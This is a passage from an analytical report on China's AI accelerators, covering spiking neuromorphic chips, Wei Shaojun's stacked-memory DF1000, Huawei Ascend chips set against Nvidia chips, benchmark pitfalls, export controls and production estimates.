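Here s_i is 1 if input i has just sent a spike and 0 otherwise, w_i is that input's weight, and λ is a number below 1 that makes the total leak away. When u reaches a threshold, the neuron sends a spike and u resets to zero.

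With λ at 0.9 and a threshold of 1, a steady input of 0.4 takes the total to 0.4, then 0.76, then 1.084, so the neuron fires on the third step. A steady input of 0.09 never takes the total above 0.9, so the neuron never fires. A neuron that doesn't fire triggers no computation in the neurons after it, and a spike only requires adding a weight, with no multiplication. Spiking chips can therefore use very little power when few neurons are firing.

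Tsinghua's best-known neuromorphic chip is Tianjic, which appeared in *Nature* in 2019. It has about 40,000 neurons and 10 million synapses across 156 cores, which can run spiking neurons, conventional neural networks or a mixture. Its developers used it to control a riderless bicycle that balanced, avoided obstacles, followed a person and obeyed spoken commands. Tianjic is a digital chip with ordinary on-chip memory, so it isn't evidence for or against the forecast about memristors.

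Spiking networks are hard to train. The usual method adjusts each weight according to how a small change would affect the output, which doesn't work directly when a spike either happens or doesn't. Researchers instead use smooth approximations, or train a conventional network and convert it to a spiking one. Memristor synapses are also subject to the crossbar's errors. In 2020, Huang and colleagues still listed unstable devices, large-scale integration and immature algorithms among the open problems of in-memory computing.

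The committee was right to put brain-inspired chips in the last stage of its forecast. *China AI-Brain Research* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2020), a CSET study, reported that China had treated brain-inspired AI as a national effort since 2016. It described neuromorphic chips as having a supporting role and found no sign of an imminent breakthrough. The systems have become much larger since then. Zhejiang University's Darwin Monkey, announced in 2025, uses 960 chips to run about 2 billion spiking neurons on roughly 2,000 watts. The study puts the human brain at 86 billion neurons and 25 watts, so the machine uses more than 3,000 times as much power per neuron, and its neurons are far simpler. A few companies sell small spiking chips for sensors, but GPUs and similar accelerators still do nearly all commercial AI work.

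### Wei Shaojun's case for stacking memory on 14 nm logic

Wei Shaojun, the committee's co-chair, now argues for a less radical design that keeps digital arithmetic and places DRAM directly on top of the processor, so the crossbar's analogue errors don't arise. Geopolitechs' translation of his November 2025 speech uses the term "processing-in-memory", but "near-memory computing" is more accurate because the arithmetic takes place in a separate logic layer.

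Wei's reasoning starts from China's lack of access to processes of 5 nm and below. Without the best transistors, Chinese chips have to waste less time and energy moving data. Hybrid bonding joins the copper contacts of two pieces of silicon directly, which allows many more connections than ordinary packaging does. Software-defined logic, the idea behind Thinker, would rearrange the arithmetic units to keep more of them in use. Wei also wants to move away from Nvidia's software, because models, chips and programming tools have all been developed to suit one another.

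Wei claimed that the design would match Nvidia's 4 nm chips, use 85% less energy than a conventional system and cost 57% as much. Tom's Hardware's *China claims domestically-designed 14nm logic chips can rival 4nm Nvidia silicon* also reports 120 TFLOPS and 2 TFLOPS per watt. The speed is modest, no higher than the V100's in 2018. If the efficiency figure is for 16-bit arithmetic, it would be impressive, not far below the B200's 2.25 TFLOPS per watt.

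The 85% saving is hard to believe if the comparison is with a 4 nm chip, because stacking can only reduce the energy used to move data. If arithmetic takes 10% of the 4 nm chip's energy, and 14 nm transistors need twice as much energy per operation, arithmetic alone would use 20% of the 4 nm chip's total. That is more than the 15% that would remain after an 85% saving. The saving is more plausible against a conventional design made on the same 14 nm process, but Wei specified only "traditional architectures" as the comparison.

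When Wei gave the speech, Tom's Hardware objected that there were no benchmarks and no confirmed working chip. It also cited heat buildup in stacked silicon, the difficulty of bonding wafers accurately at volume, and the need for software that developers would use. Wei's company, Dongfang Suanxin, has since launched its DF1000 chip, in July 2026. DIGITIMES's *Tsinghua chip veteran’s US$1.8bn 3D AI chip startup targets China’s GPU gap* (2026) dates the company's founding to two years earlier, so Wei already had a commercial interest in the design when he gave the speech.

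TrendForce's *China’s Dongfang Suanxin Unveils HBM-Free 14nm AI Chip* (2026) gives the company's specifications for the DF1000 as 520 TFLOPS at 16 bits and 6.4 TB/s of memory bandwidth. The chip has about 53% of the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's H100 and H200, which are 4 nm chips, but a third more bandwidth than the H200. It needs about 81 operations per byte read from memory to reach its full arithmetic speed, compared with roughly 206 for the H200. It should therefore do relatively well at generating text, where reading weights limits speed, and relatively badly at training. At full bandwidth it would read 140 GB of weights in 22 milliseconds, compared with 29 for the H200, if its memory could hold that much.

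TrendForce's account includes no memory capacity, power draw or independent test. Power draw would be the most useful of these, because at Wei's 2 TFLOPS per watt the DF1000 should draw about 260 watts, which anyone with a card could check. The larger systems don't add evidence yet. 快科技's *全球首款！国产3D AI芯片发布* (2026) reports 33 PFLOPS for a 64-card machine, but that is 64 times the rating of one card and ignores time lost in communication.

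Manufacturing yield could undermine the claimed cost savings. The DF1000's maker bonds whole wafers, so a faulty memory die can ruin the good processor beneath it. As an illustration, if 80% of logic dies and 90% of memory dies work, and 95% of bonds succeed, 68% of two-layer chips will work. With four memory layers, the share falls to 43%. Wei himself has acknowledged that stacking often lowers yields. A second Chinese company, 谦合益邦, powered up a chip with four DRAM layers in August 2026. 雷峰网's *谦合益邦打造全球首款4层3D DRAM存算一体芯片* notes that each layer adds to the problems of yield, reliability and heat. The company promises tenfold improvements for cloud gaming, without measured results to support them.

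Even if stacking works well, Chinese companies won't be the only ones using it. Downing (2026) reports in *Nanya-backed Piecemakers bets edge AI devices will diverge from reliance on HBM* that a Taiwanese company plans to ship DRAM bonded to processors in 2027, and the American memory maker Micron is developing something similar. A competitor could put the same memory on 3 nm logic. Wei acknowledged at the launch that limited access to advanced processes is the ultimate ceiling on performance. His company still plans to double its chip's speed twice by late 2027 to compete with Nvidia's B300, but that would give 2,080 TFLOPS, slightly less than the older B200.

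Yin Shouyi, who worked with Wei on Thinker, made a broader version of the argument in a July 2025 talk, covered in TMTPOST's *China Eyes Breakthroughs in AI Chip Power as Global Arms Race Accelerates*. He spoke about "system-technology co-optimisation", which means designing the chip, the manufacturing process and the packaging together. Normally a chip designer accepts the process a foundry offers. Yin wants engineers to simulate many combinations quickly and choose the one with the best balance of performance, power, area and cost. Stacked chips need this because the layout of the logic affects where the memory connections can go and how heat gets out.

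Qingwei, the company Yin co-founded, sells a reconfigurable module rated at 512 TFLOPS at 16 bits, and TMTPOST reports that data centres in several provinces use its chips. The reported deployments are better evidence of a usable product than a launch event, but they don't show how much the joint design method contributed or how fast the module runs a real model.

### Telling a laboratory result from a usable accelerator

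A reader can start by checking how much of the system the experiment includes. *Memristive and CMOS Devices for Neuromorphic Computing* describes an array of 165,000 phase-change cells, far more than Yao used, but the array's neurons still ran in software. An energy figure for such an array can't be used as the figure for a complete chip. A useful figure includes the converters, memory and control circuits, and is measured at a stated precision.

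The test task also matters. A popular one is recognising handwritten digits, which ordinary software has done with over 99% accuracy for years. *Optoelectronic array of photodiodes integrated with RRAMs for energy-efficient in-sensor computing* reports 95% accuracy in training and 70% in testing for a design that combines light sensors with ReRAM. A usable accelerator has to run networks that customers already want, with little or no loss of accuracy.

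Very large speed-ups usually apply to a narrow task. A Tsinghua chip that computes partly with light made headlines in 2023 for being 3,000 times faster than Nvidia's A100, but Tsinghua University's *Chinese scientists create chip that can perform AI task 3,000 times faster* says the chip could not immediately replace those in computers or phones.

Chip specifications rarely cover software, so it is easy to overlook. The Institute of Computing Technology's *Storage and Computing Integrated Chip EDA Toolchain* (2025) describes open-source tools, released by the Chinese Academy of Sciences, for designing compute-in-memory chips and fitting neural networks onto them. Developers also need to run their existing PyTorch programs without months of rewriting.

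The strongest evidence comes from large purchases and independent tests of a chip. Both could soon be available for the DF1000, which the company expects to begin shipping by the end of 2026. The most informative test would run the same public language model on the DF1000 and an H200, and report tokens per second, accuracy and the power each whole server draws.

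## Comparing later Chinese accelerators with the 2018 figures

A later Chinese chip can be compared with either of two 2018 baselines. The first is the best hardware in the world at the time, for which the white paper gives V100 and TPU figures. A chip that beats those figures has passed the 2018 frontier, but this doesn't show how much China has progressed, because American companies designed that hardware. The second baseline is China's own position in 2018, which requires figures from other sources.

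### China's own chips in 2018

The strongest Chinese data-centre chip on sale was probably the MLU100, which the startup Cambricon released in May 2018. DigiChina lists servers from Lenovo and Sugon that used it. Cambricon rated the chip at 64 TFLOPS at 16-bit precision, about half the V100's speed. Its ordinary DRAM supplied about 100 GB/s, a ninth of the V100's bandwidth.

Baidu announced its Kunlun chip in July 2018 and advertised 260 TOPS, a low-precision figure, but in December the chip was not yet available in significant quantities. Huawei's Ascend 910 was also still a plan. DCD, a data-centre trade publication, reported that the Ascend series would be available in the second quarter of 2019, and Huawei launched the 910 that August. MindSpore (2019), Huawei's AI software project, reported a speed of 256 TFLOPS at 16 bits and lower power consumption than planned. A table of Chinese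 chips on sale in December 2018 should leave the 910 out or mark it as announced.

TSMC made Huawei's main AI processors and all of Cambricon's. DigiChina's statement that every leading Chinese firm had signed up with TSMC is slightly too broad, because Baidu chose Samsung for the Kunlun. The Chinese foundry SMIC made most of Horizon Robotics' chips, but it did not begin volume production at 14 nm until late 2019, when TSMC had been making 7 nm chips for more than a year. China was fairly strong in chip design but well behind in manufacturing, so the two need separate baselines.

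### Matching the figures

Two chips' speeds should be compared in the same number format. Tom's Hardware lists the Ascend 910C, Huawei's main chip of 2025, at 800 TFLOPS with 16-bit numbers, with 128 GB of memory and 3.2 TB/s of memory bandwidth. The newer Ascend 950DT reaches at most 547 TFLOPS at 16 bits, about a third less. Huawei advertises the 950DT at 2 PFLOPS, but that is its speed with 4-bit numbers, so comparing it with the 910C's 800 TFLOPS wrongly suggests a 2.5-fold gain. The real improvements are higher memory bandwidth and support for 4-bit and 8-bit floating-point numbers, which the 910C lacks.

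Sparsity ratings cause a similar problem. Nvidia's H100 has a 16-bit speed of 989 TFLOPS, but Nvidia also advertises a 16-bit figure of 1,979 TFLOPS, which assumes that half the weights are zero. The H100's ordinary 8-bit speed is also 1,979 TFLOPS, so a reader can't tell from the number alone which rating it is.

The next step is to compare individual chips and check which version of each is being compared. Huawei sells the 950DT with 36, 32 or 28 working cores. According to Huawei's page for the Atlas 650E server, eight 950DTs provide 3.40 PFLOPS at 16 bits and 768 GB of memory, or 425 TFLOPS and 96 GB each. The fastest version has 547 TFLOPS and up to 144 GB. Whole systems are better compared with other whole systems, since a system's total depends on how many chips the maker has connected.

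Comparisons of peak speed should also include measured speed. The 910C's peak 16-bit speed is 81% of the H100's, but researchers at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek found that it reached about 60% of the H100's performance in inference. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire uses this result to support a point about training, where the figure could be quite different. Software alone can change measured speed. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI computing, cites a test in which the same model of Nvidia rack produced 1,920 tokens per second per GPU with one inference program and 9,228 with another.

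### MLPerf and the missing benchmark

The committee complained in 2018 that no public, comprehensive benchmark for AI chips existed, but the first training results from MLPerf, a set of tests now run by the industry consortium MLCommons, came out in the same month as the white paper.

MLPerf's training tests measure how long a system takes to train a specified network to a set accuracy. Its inference tests measure how many inputs a system processes per second while meeting an accuracy target and, in some tests, a limit on delay. A chip that gains speed by using very low precision fails if its accuracy falls below the target, and delays in memory access slow a chip's result however high its peak rating. But participation is voluntary, companies tune their entries heavily, and they don't have to report power use.

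Chinese chips have appeared in MLPerf only occasionally. Alibaba entered its Hanguang 800 in the first inference round in 2019, Chinese research institutes submitted results for the first Ascend 910 in 2020 and 2021, and the startup Biren entered its BR104 in 2022. Chinese server makers such as Inspur appear much more often, but usually with Nvidia GPUs. There seem to be no MLPerf results for Huawei's 910B, 910C or 950.

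Export controls may be part of the reason, because published results help American officials judge how capable a chip is. China's official chip assessments don't provide the missing results. The assessment that placed the Ascend 950 at Level II in September 2026 covers security and reliability, according to Digitimes (2026).

### A worked comparison

The Ascend 950DT is the newest Huawei accelerator in use. *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (ServerNews, 2026) describes a $150 million cluster of 950DTs that began serving foreign customers in November. Nvidia's current chip is Rubin, and *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) reports that systems built on it brought in $20 billion in their first quarter.

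The speeds below are peak 16-bit ratings without sparsity, and the 950DT is the fastest version. Rubin's bandwidth is the 19.2 TB/s that Nvidia now lists. Epoch AI uses the earlier figure of 22 TB/s. That figure would give Rubin 24 times the V100's bandwidth and 5.5 times the 950DT's, and would lower its operations per byte to about 182.

| Chip | TFLOPS | Memory | Bandwidth | Operations per byte |
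|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia V100 (white paper) | 120 | 16 GB | 0.9 TB/s | 133 |
| Huawei Ascend 910 (2019) | 256 | 32 GB | 1.2 TB/s | 213 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT (2026) | 547 | 144 GB | 4.0 TB/s | 137 |
| Nvidia Rubin (2026) | 4,000 | 288 GB | 19.2 TB/s | 208 |

| Ratio | Speed | Memory | Bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910 to V100 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| 950DT to V100 | 4.6 | 9.0 | 4.4 |
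| 950DT to Ascend 910 | 2.1 | 4.5 | 3.3 |
| Rubin to V100 | 33 | 18 | 21 |
| Rubin to 950DT | 7.3 | 2.0 | 4.8 |

The 950DT easily beats the V100 on speed, memory and bandwidth. But Huawei's 910 was twice as fast as the V100, while the 950DT is only about a seventh as fast as Rubin. The V100 comparison somewhat overstates Huawei's starting position, because the V100 was already two years old when the 910 came out. Nvidia's A100, which followed in 2020, reached 312 TFLOPS, or 1.2 times the speed of the 910. Nvidia's lead has since grown to 7.3 times.

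The gap is smaller for generating text, where the time needed to read the model's weights limits speed. A 950DT could read 140 GB of weights in 35 milliseconds, compared with 7.3 milliseconds for Rubin at 19.2 TB/s, or 6.4 milliseconds at 22 TB/s. The weights would barely fit in the 144 GB version, with almost no room for key-value caches, and would not fit in the 96 GB version.

Chinese manufacturing has also improved more than a doubling of 16-bit speed in seven years suggests. TSMC made the first 910 on an advanced 7 nm process. The 950 is expected to be made mainly by SMIC, which could not yet mass-produce 14 nm chips in 2018.

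### A Huawei cluster

Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 connects 384 of the company's 910C chips across 16 racks and is rated at about 300 PFLOPS for 16-bit calculations. That is 150 times the rating of the DGX-2, the 16-GPU Nvidia system in the white paper. In 2025, the research firm SemiAnalysis put the Huawei system's power draw at about 560 kW, compared with 10 kW for the DGX-2.

| System | 16-bit speed | Power | TFLOPS per watt |
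|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia DGX-2 (2018) | 2 PFLOPS | 10 kW | 0.2 |
| Huawei CloudMatrix 384 (2025) | 300 PFLOPS | 560 kW | 0.54 |
| Nvidia GB200 NVL72 (2025) | 180 PFLOPS | 145 kW | 1.24 |

The Huawei system is 1.7 times as fast as its Nvidia contemporary but needs almost four times the power. Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin rack comes close to the Huawei system's speed with 72 chips. Customers still buy Huawei's systems, and TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026) reports that more than 1,000 of the 910C systems were in place by September.

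For the newer Atlas 950, Huawei lists 64 of the 950DT chips in a cabinet and a 100 kW power supply. With the fastest chips, that comes to 35 PFLOPS, or 0.35 TFLOPS per watt if the cabinet draws the full 100 kW. It probably draws less, so its efficiency should be higher.

Connecting more chips also has drawbacks that the total speed doesn't show. Epoch AI points out that every GPU in an Nvidia rack can exchange data with the others at full speed. In the largest Atlas 950 design, with 8,192 chips, data travelling between distant chips has to cross shared links, which can become congested. The system can work well if software keeps most of the traffic between neighbouring chips, but Huawei hasn't published the figures needed to judge how well this works.

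### The limits the white paper left out

Chinese companies now face several limits beyond the white paper's two bottlenecks.

The United States cut Huawei off from TSMC in 2020. In October 2022 it banned exports to China of AI chips at least as capable as the A100, and in December 2024 it extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The Trump administration announced in December 2025 that it would allow sales of Nvidia's H200, but this has not restored the trade. In its forecast for the quarter ending in January 2027, NVIDIA (2026) assumes no revenue from data-centre processors in China.

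Huawei has also obtained restricted foreign components despite the export controls. McGuire reports that TSMC illicitly made nearly three million Ascend dies for Huawei in 2023 and 2024, and Epoch AI cites a teardown that found TSMC dies and Korean HBM in the 910C. The 910C is therefore poor evidence of what Chinese factories can make.

SMIC lacks the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that TSMC uses for its best processes. It can print fine patterns with older machines by exposing each layer several times, but this is slower and makes errors more likely. By Epoch AI's figures, SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, half as many as the TSMC process used for Rubin. CEIAS's *Where China’s AI chip supply chain stands in 2026* (2026) puts Chinese logic manufacturing three to five years behind TSMC and casts doubt on whether China's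 prototype extreme ultraviolet machines are reliable yet.

Low yields probably explain why the 950 is slower than the 910C at 16 bits. Huawei shrank each of the chip's two dies from about 665 mm² to about 400 mm². Epoch AI illustrates the effect of die size by assuming that 70% of 137 mm² phone chips work. At the same defect rate, about 18% of the 665 mm² dies and 35% of the 400 mm² dies would work. A wafer also holds about 1.7 times as many of the smaller dies, so Huawei would get more than three times as many good dies from each wafer. Switching off faulty cores makes some of the defective dies usable, which would explain the three versions of the 950DT. The earlier 910B also had fewer active cores than the original 910, and CSET suspected poor yields or limited capacity at SMIC.

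HBM is even scarcer. Huawei split the 950 into two products that share a processor die. The 950DT has the fast memory, while the 950PR has only 1.6 TB/s of memory bandwidth, so it suits prefill much better than decode. Huawei calls the 950PR's memory its own HBM, but Epoch AI thinks it is closer to the cheaper DRAM used in phones, partly because a photograph appears to show it too far from the processor to be HBM.

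Software is a further handicap. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips but went back to Nvidia when it could not complete a run, even with help from Huawei's engineers. But in September 2026 its chief executive told investors that the company aimed to rely on Huawei chips for training. If DeepSeek trains a leading model on them, that will be much better evidence of what the chips can do than any specification.

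### How many chips China makes

Epoch AI's central estimate is that Huawei, China's largest AI chip designer, will produce 1.5 million accelerators in 2026. Epoch converts these chips into H100 equivalents, counting each 910C as about 0.8 of an H100 and each 950, in either version, as about 0.5.

| Chip | Units in 2026 | Memory | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | Probably not HBM | 380,000 |
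| 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, mostly stockpiled | 350,000 |
| 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM | 120,000 |
| 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM | 40,000 |

The total is about 880,000 H100 equivalents, just under 4% of the 23 million that Epoch AI expects from Nvidia. It would be about 780,000 if every 950 were the slowest version, which runs at 804 TFLOPS in 8-bit arithmetic. The split between products is also uncertain, and Epoch AI calls its smuggling figure highly speculative.

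In December 2025, McGuire assumed one million Huawei chips in 2026 in the central case and two million in the aggressive one. Their combined computing power would be less than 3% of Nvidia's in the central case and about 4 to 5% in the aggressive one, so the two analyses largely agree about 2026.

The estimates differ much more for 2025. The US Commerce Department expected China to make 200,000 AI chips that year. SemiAnalysis expected 200,000 to 300,000 from Huawei, because it thought Huawei had enough processor dies for many more but not enough high-bandwidth memory (HBM). McGuire deliberately assumed an extreme 800,000, twice the highest public estimate at the time, and Epoch AI now estimates 800,000.

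The higher figure looks more plausible. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese firms stockpiled about 13 million 16 GB HBM stacks before the controls took effect, enough for roughly 1.6 million 910C chips. Huawei's reported deployments also suggest a higher figure. They rose from just over 300 of its 384-chip systems in September 2025 to more than 1,000 a year later. If the additional 700 systems were full-sized, they alone used about 270,000 chips. However, some may have been smaller, and Huawei has an interest in reporting large numbers.

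McGuire and Epoch AI disagree more deeply about what holds Huawei back. McGuire emphasises SMIC. Its process is stuck at 7 nm, the 950 has less processing power than the 910C, and TSMC may have made most or even all of the earlier Ascend dies. On this view, Huawei's output will fall to 1 or 2% of Nvidia's by 2027. Epoch AI emphasises HBM, since chips with Chinese HBM make up only about a sixth of this year's production. It expects Chinese memory makers to expand quickly, which would cut Nvidia's advantage in usable HBM from 73 times Huawei's domestic supply in 2026 to 11 times in 2028 and leave slower chips as Huawei's main problem.

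Epoch AI has the better explanation for 2026, because Huawei would hardly put slow memory on half its chips if it had enough fast memory. McGuire's argument will matter more as the TSMC dies run out. Neither Epoch AI nor McGuire expects Huawei to catch up soon. Epoch AI estimates that with only Chinese HBM, Huawei would still produce about 1% of Nvidia's computing power in 2028.

### Common errors

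Most mistakes in these comparisons leave a visible trace:

- Mixed number formats usually show up as a gain in speed far larger than the gain in bandwidth. Setting the 950DT's 4-bit speed against the first 910's 16-bit speed gives a factor of 7.8 instead of 2.1.
- An unexplained factor of two often comes from counting dies as chips. Nvidia announced its Rubin rack as the NVL144, counting dies, and later renamed it the NVL72.
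- Link speeds can also differ by a factor of two, because some companies add the data going out to the data coming in. Huawei's 2 TB/s for the 950 appears to be a two-way figure, and it describes the links between chips, not the memory.
- A roadmap figure has a future date or no matching product page. Huawei announced the Atlas 950 with up to 8,192 chips, but its product page lists configurations of 64 and 1,024.
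- A market share that seems surprisingly high may count units. By Epoch AI's estimates, Huawei will make a quarter as many accelerators as Nvidia in 2026, with less than 4% of the computing power.
- A claim that a chip is fully Chinese should name the foundry and the memory supplier. If it names only the designer, the chip may resemble the 910C, with a Chinese design and foreign silicon.
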